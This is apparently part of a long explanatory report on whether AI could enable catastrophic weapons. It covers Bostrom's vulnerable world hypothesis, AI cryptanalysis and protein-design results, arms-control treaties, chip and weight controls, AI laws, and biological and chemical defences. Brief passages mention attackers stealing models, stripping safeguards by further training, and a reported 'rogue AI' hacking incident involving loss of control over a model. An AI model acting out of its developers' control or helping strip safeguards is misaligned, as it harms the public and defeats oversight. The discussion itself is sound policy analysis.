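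Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have closed its physics departments, but people would have wondered why, and scientists abroad would have carried on. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and enforced a ban on them with constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls that the optimistic scenario, and thinks humanity was lucky that real nuclear weapons are so difficult to make.

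The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, it predicts that technology, if it keeps advancing, will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone abhors.
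- States have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global economic output of more than half for over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people, so the hypothesis concerns events far worse than the catastrophic misuse defined here.

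The more harm a weapon does, the less easy it has to be to make before it threatens civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, though a group like Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. If the same team could instead make a germ in that year that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The bomb might not meet Bostrom's standard for a black ball, but one explosion in a crowded city could still be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

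A discovery can also be dangerous without giving anyone a new weapon. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track, so that each nuclear power fears the other will strike first. AI might create the same danger by weakening second-strike capability. Bostrom leaves open whether his "vulnerable world hypothesis" is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

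### Faster and cheaper invention

AI would raise the risk if it helped people invent technologies faster than they could prepare for them. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could compress decades of research into a few years and produce new weapons before anyone has built safeguards. It quotes a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that biologists could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

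Governments were slow to respond to nuclear weapons even when humans did the research. Twelve years passed between Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction and the bombing of Hiroshima, and another 23 before states began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If AI made research ten times as fast, 23 years of diplomacy would leave time for discoveries that would otherwise take 230 years.

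But fast thinking alone can't make research ten times as fast. Suppose that reading, designing and analysing take up 60% of a project and experiments take up 40%. If AI reduced the thinking time to zero, the project would still take 40% as long, a speed-up of only 2.5 times. A tenfold speed-up would also require cutting the experiments to a quarter of their original length. AI might do this by running experiments faster or by choosing them so well that scientists needed far fewer. Nobody knows how many experiments good judgement can replace, and the prediction for biology depends on it.

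*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, argues that AI will help design cheap and very lethal weapons while the price of the AI itself keeps falling, so the means of mass destruction will spread unless governments intervene. Its examples include two weapons that nobody has made. One is a swarm of armed drones the size of bumblebees, over 20 million of which could fit in a shipping container. The other is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses and might escape detection by immune systems.

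This argument works best where design is most of the cost. In the Manhattan Project, the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, accounted for about 4% of the spending, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for more than 80%. A superhuman designer working for free would have saved little money unless it had also found a cheaper way to make the material. *AI and Cheap Weapons* accepts this about nuclear weapons, but it also applies to the drones. At $10 each, 20 million of them would cost $200 million, and someone would have to build a factory that could make them.

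### What AI had discovered by late 2026

The clearest evidence that AI can produce new knowledge relevant to security comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

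For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice.

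The same model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it is still far from practical, and it works only on a weakened version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. Other models have similar skills. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models took a code-breaking test with 191 tasks, and that each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve of the full-strength ones.

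In November Anthropic followed with results on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids of points with many dimensions. Some lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes them more efficient, and the US standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers rely on them. Anthropic's new quantum algorithm attacks certain problems on these structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. As the structured pieces get larger, the work grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed, though still faster than any fixed power of the size.

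CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, calls the amount of computation the attack needs "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards, and older attacks need vastly less computation. Stronger versions of the standards also use more pieces of the same size rather than larger pieces, whereas the new algorithm does best as the pieces grow. Ryan (2026) also explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that lattice cryptography is not broken. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but can't say whether the improvements will threaten real systems. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for using lattices without extra structure.

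AI has had more modest success in designing physical things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, reports that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs tested (about 11%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, reported a success rate of 19%, although such rates can be hard to compare when the targets differ.

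Binding to a target is an early step in making a medicine, and would be in making anything harmful too. The experiment shows that a general model can do useful design work in biology, but not that it is better than the best human specialists or that its designs would do anything beyond binding.

### Where human researchers still do better

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. Three weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported a top score of 65% on similar tasks, so the shortfall may not last long.

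These failures are compatible with the success against HAWK. An attack on HAWK has a fixed goal, and a computer can check whether it works, but research planning rarely offers such a clear test. The search also needed only one success, so it didn't matter that one of Claude's agents rejected the key idea as infeasible, because another kept working on it. People also chose the targets. When Anthropic's researcher first asked Claude to attack AES, Claude gave up, saying "there's nothing easy to find", and needed several messages urging it to continue.

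An AI model's skill also varies between fields that seem closely related. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at programming. A model can be superhuman at one kind of research and mediocre at another, so its mathematical results alone are weak evidence of its ability to develop weapons.

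### From a correct answer to a working weapon

Computers can quickly check results in mathematics and programming, as they can in hacking, which is largely why AI has advanced in these fields first. Companies can train a model on millions of problems and automatically reward correct answers, and the finished model can test its own ideas as it works. A program that tests one idea every ten seconds gets through 1,000 in less than three hours. A laboratory that runs ten week-long tests at a time would need almost two years for the same number.

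Checking can slow research down even in mathematics. Anthropic could confirm the attack on HAWK by running it, but the attack on AES is too large to run. Claude found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. This problem had eased by November. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), an article on the security news site The Record, reports that a proof-checking program had verified the lattice proofs.

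An AI better than any human expert still couldn't confirm that a new weapon works without testing it. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about six megatons, with a range of four to eight. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. They were among the world's leading experts and had a decade of experience with nuclear weapons. Modern simulations are much better, but they depend on measurements from past tests, which don't exist for a new weapon. Testing takes time and materials, and it can reveal the project to neighbours or foreign spies.

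AI could therefore be superhuman in research without being superhuman at causing physical harm. The table compares the abilities involved.

| Ability | Evidence by late 2026 | What physical harm would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas that no expert has had | New attacks on cryptographic schemes | Equally good ideas about germs, chemicals or machines |
| Designing physical things | About 11% of tested protein designs bound to their targets | Designs that survive production, storage and release |
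| Choosing and judging research | Rapid progress, but still below Epoch AI's standard for employees | Good judgement over long projects with slow feedback |
| Running experiments and production | Mostly simulated laboratory work | Real equipment, materials and somewhere to work unnoticed |

### Laboratories that run themselves

Automation could close part of this gap. In an automated laboratory, AI proposes a design, machines make and test it, and the AI uses the result to improve the next one. The protein experiment shows how much testing matters. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, a list of 20 will contain about two that work on average, but someone without a laboratory can't tell which they are. Someone who can test all 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works.

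80,000 Hours warns that automating laboratory processes could make it easier for malicious people to produce a pandemic virus. Machines that handled cells and liquids reliably would replace much of the tacit knowledge that Aum lacked. But they would not make cells grow faster, and the attacker would still need a starting strain or the means to make one. A small group would probably have to rent time in someone else's laboratory, where the owner could check what the group was making.

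Robots that could build and run factories would have a larger effect. If they could also mine ore, assemble machines and repair each other, the cost of a weapon would fall towards the cost of its energy and raw materials. Even a nuclear programme would then need few workers, though it would still need uranium, a lot of equipment and a site. Governments and large companies would have such robots long before a terrorist cell did, because existing factories would have to build the first ones.

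### Is this an argument against all science?

Chemistry produced both fertiliser and poison gas. If AI is too dangerous because it speeds up discovery, then every university seems too dangerous as well. A society that couldn't cope with a weapon invented by AI couldn't cope with the same weapon if people invented it.

This objection is largely right about the urn, which would hold the same balls whoever drew them. Bostrom proposes delaying the most dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs that are easier to build. He does not conclude that science should stop, and considers permanent stagnation itself a catastrophe.

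Faster science could increase the number of weapons that have no defence at any moment, even while shortening the time each one goes unopposed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scientists normally need five years to invent a defence and governments need three more to put it in place, so each weapon is unopposed for eight years. If AI makes research ten times as fast but governments stay as slow as before, that period shrinks to three and a half years. But new weapons also arrive ten times as often, so on average more than four times as many are unopposed at any moment. The danger over the next decade therefore rises. The total danger from a fixed set of inventions may fall, because each is unopposed for less time, but not if an early weapon destroys the society that was supposed to benefit later.

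AI also differs from ordinary science in who controls the research. Scientists sometimes refuse to pursue dangerous ideas. Szilard urged other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. In 2024 researchers, including some who had once hoped to create mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. An AI system that did research for anyone who paid would remove this check unless its developers trained it to refuse. HAWK's weakness came to light through a non-specialist, and a person with worse intentions might direct a similar search.

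### Inventions that nobody uses

A dangerous invention does no harm if everyone who could use it decides not to, as nuclear-armed states have decided since 1945. Such restraint is less reassuring when many people could make the new weapon.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. If the rate were one in a million, and the same among people able to make a weapon of mass destruction, there would be a 0.1% chance that at least one of 1,000 such people would use it. With a million people the chance would be 63%, and with ten million it would be nearly 100%.

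Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might lower the risk from an easy weapon of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one attacker or a million to devastate civilisation with the weapon, and halving the number of attackers prevents this only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If each power of ten in the range is equally likely, the chance of that is small, because a factor of two is only 0.3 of a power of ten. That is 5% of a range covering six powers of ten, or 10% of a range covering three.

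The objection is much stronger for a weapon that only a few states can make. 80,000 Hours thinks terrorists and rogue states are less likely to have AI capable of inventing new weapons, because large companies and leading governments will probably control it, though others might steal a model or get around its safeguards. If they do control it, the danger depends mainly on whether the invention gives those governments a reason to attack. A secret design may also spread beyond them, since files are easy to copy.

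### There may be nothing to find

Perhaps no weapon can be both cheap and catastrophic. Physics sets limits that no intelligence can remove. *AI and Cheap Weapons* mentions bombs made of antimatter, which releases enormous energy when it touches ordinary matter. But making one gram would take at least 50 gigawatt-hours, the output of a large power station for about two days, and existing particle accelerators are at least a billion times less efficient than that. AI could improve the accelerators but could not reduce the energy needed below 50 gigawatt-hours.

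Past experience offers only limited reassurance about future discoveries, because inventors have so far found only what human minds could reach, and superhuman AI might find more. Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. CIRG mentions in passing that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for any computer. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours cites, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks by 2120 at 1 in 30, but no data could confirm this estimate.

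A cheap catastrophic weapon seems most plausible in biology, because a germ gets its energy and materials from the people it infects. Grey and Segerie put the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 50 to 100 million, or roughly 3% to 6% of everyone then alive. That is below Bostrom's threshold for devastation but thousands of times above the threshold for catastrophic misuse. Since natural germs have already killed on this scale, the uncertainty is about how difficult and expensive such a weapon would be to make, and better research could lower both.

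## Can AI be controlled and defended against as older weapons have been?

Governments can protect people from a dangerous technology by keeping it away from those who would misuse it, or by making an attack less harmful. They rely mostly on control and deterrence for nuclear weapons, because very little protects a city from a nuclear explosion. They rely much more on defence when the threat is disease. AI can contribute to many kinds of attack, so the best mix of these approaches depends on which attack a government is trying to prevent.

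### What the older treaties hold on to

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and every other member promised not to build any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these members keep their promise by tracking fissile material. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can learn a lot by carefully measuring how much plutonium a state has, because no one can copy it or send it electronically.

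In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Alliances and high costs also held countries back, so the treaty deserves only part of the credit. It has also had serious failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Iraq hid a weapons programme while a member, and Libya secretly bought centrifuge parts from a smuggling network. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal the next year and later built a bomb.

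The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons for every member. Members declare their stocks and the factories that handle certain listed chemicals, and inspectors visit these sites. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But inspectors can easily miss what a government doesn't declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Members may demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

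The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a similar ban, but no global agency checks compliance with it or enforces it (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its military laboratories and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Inspection is also harder for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because a few cells can grow into a dangerous quantity within days and the equipment that grows them is also used to make vaccines.

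These treaties bind governments. A cult that makes nerve agent in its own building does not declare it, so the police have to stop the cult. Controls on fissile material are the exception, because guarding the material stops terrorists as well as states.

| Technology | What controls hold on to | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material and the plants that make it | IAEA inspectors | States can stay out, cheat or leave |
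| Chemical | Listed chemicals and declared factories | Treaty inspectors | Undeclared stocks; small secret workshops |
| Biological | A legal ban | No inspectorate | Cheating is easy to hide |
| AI | Chips, model weights and access to models | Mostly the developers | Weights are easy to copy |

### Chips, weights and access

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips that very few companies can make. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe a supply chain in which one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government that controls chip exports can therefore slow a rival's efforts to train new models. It can do much less about a model that already exists, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did.

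Developers can also guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. A thief can copy the weights and leave the originals on the owner's computers, so the theft may go unnoticed, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the store. The thief can also make as many copies of the weights as they like, while plutonium can be used only once. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to transfer over an internet connection of one gigabit per second.

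A company that keeps its model's weights secret can decide who uses the model. It can check customers' identities, watch for dangerous requests and close accounts. It can also restrict a model to a small group, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had added 150 organisations to that group. Controls on older weapons have no equivalent, since nobody can remotely disable a stolen bomb. But this control works only while the weights stay secret and the company chooses to use it.

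### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear controls are the wrong model for AI. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They think chips don't meet that standard because smugglers have moved large numbers into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. AI is also a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero add that a nuclear power station can run without the steps that make bomb material, but AI has no separate mode for peaceful use. They also point out that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

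Those who defend the comparison usually cite the scale of possible harm first. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology because failures of either could be irreversible and global, but concedes that treaties may be too slow because AI spreads so fast. Others emphasize the supply of chips. Even critics such as Klyman and Piliero accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

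*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars compare AI to nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that pair nuclear terms with AI, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up their references. The 43 works selected cover four problems: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

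Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives scholars an existing vocabulary for deterrence, and the proposal to deter rivals by sabotage borrows from it. The analogy also provides warnings. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. One of the reviewed works concludes that rivals will see any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead the same way. Ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed such a plan.

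Hatz finds that most of the works stress the limits of the "IAEA for AI" idea. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and no disaster comparable to Hiroshima has united governments about the danger of AI. The works disagree about how far inspectors could verify an agreement. One argues that the problem could be reduced to a scale that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Another favours controlling chips but notes that they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that the release of a trained model has no close nuclear parallel.

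The review describes how scholars use the nuclear analogy, but it cannot establish that their lessons are right. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not examine a nuclear case closely, so the selection probably favours scholars who thought the comparison worth making.

Each camp is right about a different stage. Training a leading model is somewhat like enriching uranium because it needs scarce equipment and large buildings, but copying the finished model needs neither. Horowitz and Kahn claim that AI's value is continuous, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. That is true of a country's economic or military strength, but it is less reassuring about misuse. If some level of ability is enough to guide a novice through making a virus, a model that reaches that level stays dangerous even when it is old.

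The dispute also matters less for nuclear weapons than for biological weapons, because fissile material would stay scarce even if AI escaped all control. No other barrier to biological weapons is as strong, so weak control over AI does more harm there.

### What a lead of some months buys

A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and security researchers can study it freely. But once a developer has released such a model, it can't take it back, because a ban on later downloads would not affect the copies already made. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

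The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed ones. An ability that worries a closed developer today will therefore probably be available to everyone, without monitoring, within about a year. The delay is useful if defenders can finish preparing before it ends. The table uses invented round numbers and assumes that defenders start work on the day a closed model first shows the ability.

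| Defence | Time to put in place | Time exposed if the lag is 6 months | Time exposed if the lag is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the most important software | 3 months | None | None |
| Updating the screening of DNA orders | 9 months | 3 months | None |
| Stockpiling good masks for key workers | 2 years | 18 months | 12 months |
| Cleaning the air in most public buildings | 10 years | 9.5 years | 9 years |

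Doubling the lag would help DNA screening a lot but make almost no difference to clean air. The lag is also shorter in practice than it looks. If testers take two months to recognise the danger and governments take another two to act, a six-month lag leaves two months for defensive work. The lag disappears if someone steals the closed model or gets around its safeguards. Defenders gain little from the lag unless they can use the stronger model themselves, which is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing.

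### Rules for developers in December 2026

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, mitigates it and protects unreleased model weights. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

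The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the one used here. It also applies a version of marginal risk by excluding information from a model if people could get much the same information from a source other than such a model. It exempts lawful activity by the federal government, so it does little about misuse by government.

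According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law first makes companies produce evidence about the risks because regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while regulating too late may leave people exposed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

This approach depends on the quality of the frameworks companies write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them, which makes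 a law against breaking them hard to enforce. The scores cover only the documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

Some incidents also fall outside the law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover an OpenAI hacking incident. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if the loss of control kills or injures someone or does enough harm to meet the law's test for catastrophe.

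The law's definition of a frontier model, one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, may be a bigger gap. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's statement that its leading models have mostly used no more than that, and sometimes considerably less. A reply to the post suggests that the largest, such as Mythos, probably used more. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations today would need a ninth of that in two years. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the computing AI needs. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definition.

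Some researchers want to measure ability more directly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in the measure. It doesn't account for the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do for an attacker.

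The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine is €15 million if that is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, far more than a California penalty.

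The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and says it will use these powers if talks are not enough. It may also lack the staff to use them well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate, and a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An order to withdraw a model works well when a company runs the model on its own servers, but if the model is open-weight, the order can stop only further distribution by companies that obey.

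The US federal government relies on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #83* that the accord covers AI in general, despite its name. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

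The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have now agreed to some. By December 31, each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The reported deadlines do not include one for completing the audits. All six companies are American, so the accord does not cover the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models.

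### When growing investment helps the attacker

If attackers will eventually get capable AI, the risk depends on whether defenders gain more from it. Security scholars use the term "offence-defence balance" for the resources needed to attack successfully relative to those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. In its simple models of land invasions and hacking, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

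A small army can't cover a long border, so if both sides add troops, the attacker can push more of them through a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to hold the whole line, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

In a simplified software example, a program has five flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability p. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't repaired it. If the defender repairs everything it finds, the chance that a particular flaw is usable is p × (1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5. The last column shows the result if the defender repairs only 80% of the flaws it finds.

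| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of a usable flaw, all found flaws repaired | Chance of a usable flaw, 80% of found flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 38% | 38% |
| 50% | 76% | 83% |
| 90% | 38% | 77% |
| 99% | 5% | 68% |

As AI improves the search for both sides, they move down the table. The middle column shows Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern of a dangerous period followed by a safer one. In the last column the safer period barely arrives, because the defender knows about the flaws but doesn't fix them all. Eventual safety therefore requires that the attacker's options be few enough for the defender to find nearly all of them, and that the defender be able to act on what it finds.

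### Germs

Biology meets these conditions less well than software. A virus can have an enormous number of harmful variants, and nobody can update the human immune system overnight. A vaccine usually protects against one germ and its close relatives, so a defender who prepares vaccines one at a time may never catch up. Broader defences look better because they work against new germs or block a step that many attacks share.

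Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer. This keeps material from an attacker, as guarding plutonium does, but almost every supplier has to screen properly. If an attacker can try 20 suppliers and each has a 10% chance of failing to screen properly, the chance that at least one will fill the order is 88%. Reducing each supplier's failure rate to 1% lowers that to 18%. Screening also can't stop someone who grows a natural strain or makes the DNA on their own machine.

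AI can help both attackers and defenders. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software often missed AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This quick success for defenders depended on friendly researchers finding the weakness first.

If a germ does get out, early detection saves many people, provided officials act on the warning. In the earlier example of an outbreak that doubles each round, testing sewage or airport air might reveal the disease after six rounds, when about 1,300 people have caught it, instead of after ten, when about 20,000 have.

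Vaccines come later. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and an international coalition aims to cut such delays to 100 days. AI might speed up the design, but trials and manufacturing would still take time. If each round of infection lasts five days, 100 days is 20 rounds. If new infections doubled every round, they would grow about a millionfold in that time, although a real epidemic would start to run out of people to infect before then. If masks and cleaner air held the reproduction number to 1.1, new infections would grow only about sevenfold. So even if a vaccine were ready in 100 days, other measures would have to slow the disease until then.

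Defenders also don't need to stop all transmission, because an outbreak dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If this reproduction number is 2, cutting transmission by 60% would lower it to 0.8. Good ventilation and masks would do this whichever respiratory germ the attacker chose, with or without AI. For a germ as contagious as measles, whose reproduction number can exceed 12, they would need to cut transmission by more than 90%.

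### Chemicals

Unlike an epidemic, a chemical attack doesn't grow, so defenders need to detect it within minutes rather than weeks. Sensors, antidotes and trained rescue crews save lives, but only where they are present. A city with 300 underground stations has to equip all of them, because an attacker can choose any one. AI does little to change this disadvantage. Defenders have their best chance earlier, when the attacker has to buy unusual chemicals in quantity and a supplier might question the order.

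The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any poison as a weapon, listed or not, so a new nerve agent designed by AI would be illegal from the day someone made it. But the treaty's routine declarations and inspections cover listed chemicals. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the list only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. AI that proposed new agents by the thousand could make a list of finished poisons much less useful. Controls on ingredients would work better than such a list if many of the new molecules needed the same ingredients.

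### Defending downstream of the model

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse should sit mainly downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker tries to do harm. A model usually has little information about how its output will be used. The same persuasive email could be ordinary marketing or the start of a fraud. A model that refused every request with a possible bad use would be nearly useless. Email filters and banks' fraud checks have more of the context, and they also work against criminals who use no AI.

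Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust attempts to stop AI from spreading. They argue that a ban on powerful models would take severe measures to enforce as training became cheaper, and that the ban would concentrate power in a few companies. If it then failed, a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening many separate defences so that no single failure is disastrous.

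The case for relying on defences is persuasive for fraud and most hacking, where defenders can update software quickly and learn from many small attacks. It is weaker for pandemics. Anyone can copy a model in hours, but a vaccine factory takes years to build, and a society may not get a series of small engineered pandemics to learn from. No defence can reliably stop a large nuclear attack once it is launched either, so prevention depends on controls on material and the restraint of leaders. Physical defences also need funding. Cleaner air in schools would reduce ordinary colds and influenza, which gives governments a reason to pay for it even if no attack ever comes, but they have long known this and have mostly not acted.

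The two approaches support each other when they fail for different reasons. If a model's safeguards let through one in ten would-be attackers, and DNA screening lets through one in ten of those, only one in a hundred gets past both. If attackers can use an equally capable open-weight model, they can avoid the safeguards, and ten in a hundred get through. Screening then stops ninety in a hundred instead of nine, so it becomes more valuable as control over models weakens.

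Controlling models is most useful for gaining time to build defences, and the slowest defences need to be started earliest. A country may want clean air in most of its public buildings by the time open-weight models can guide a novice through making a virus. To achieve that, it may have to start years before any model has this ability, when the evidence that it will need the protection is still weak.

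## How do experts rate the risk beside nuclear war and climate change?

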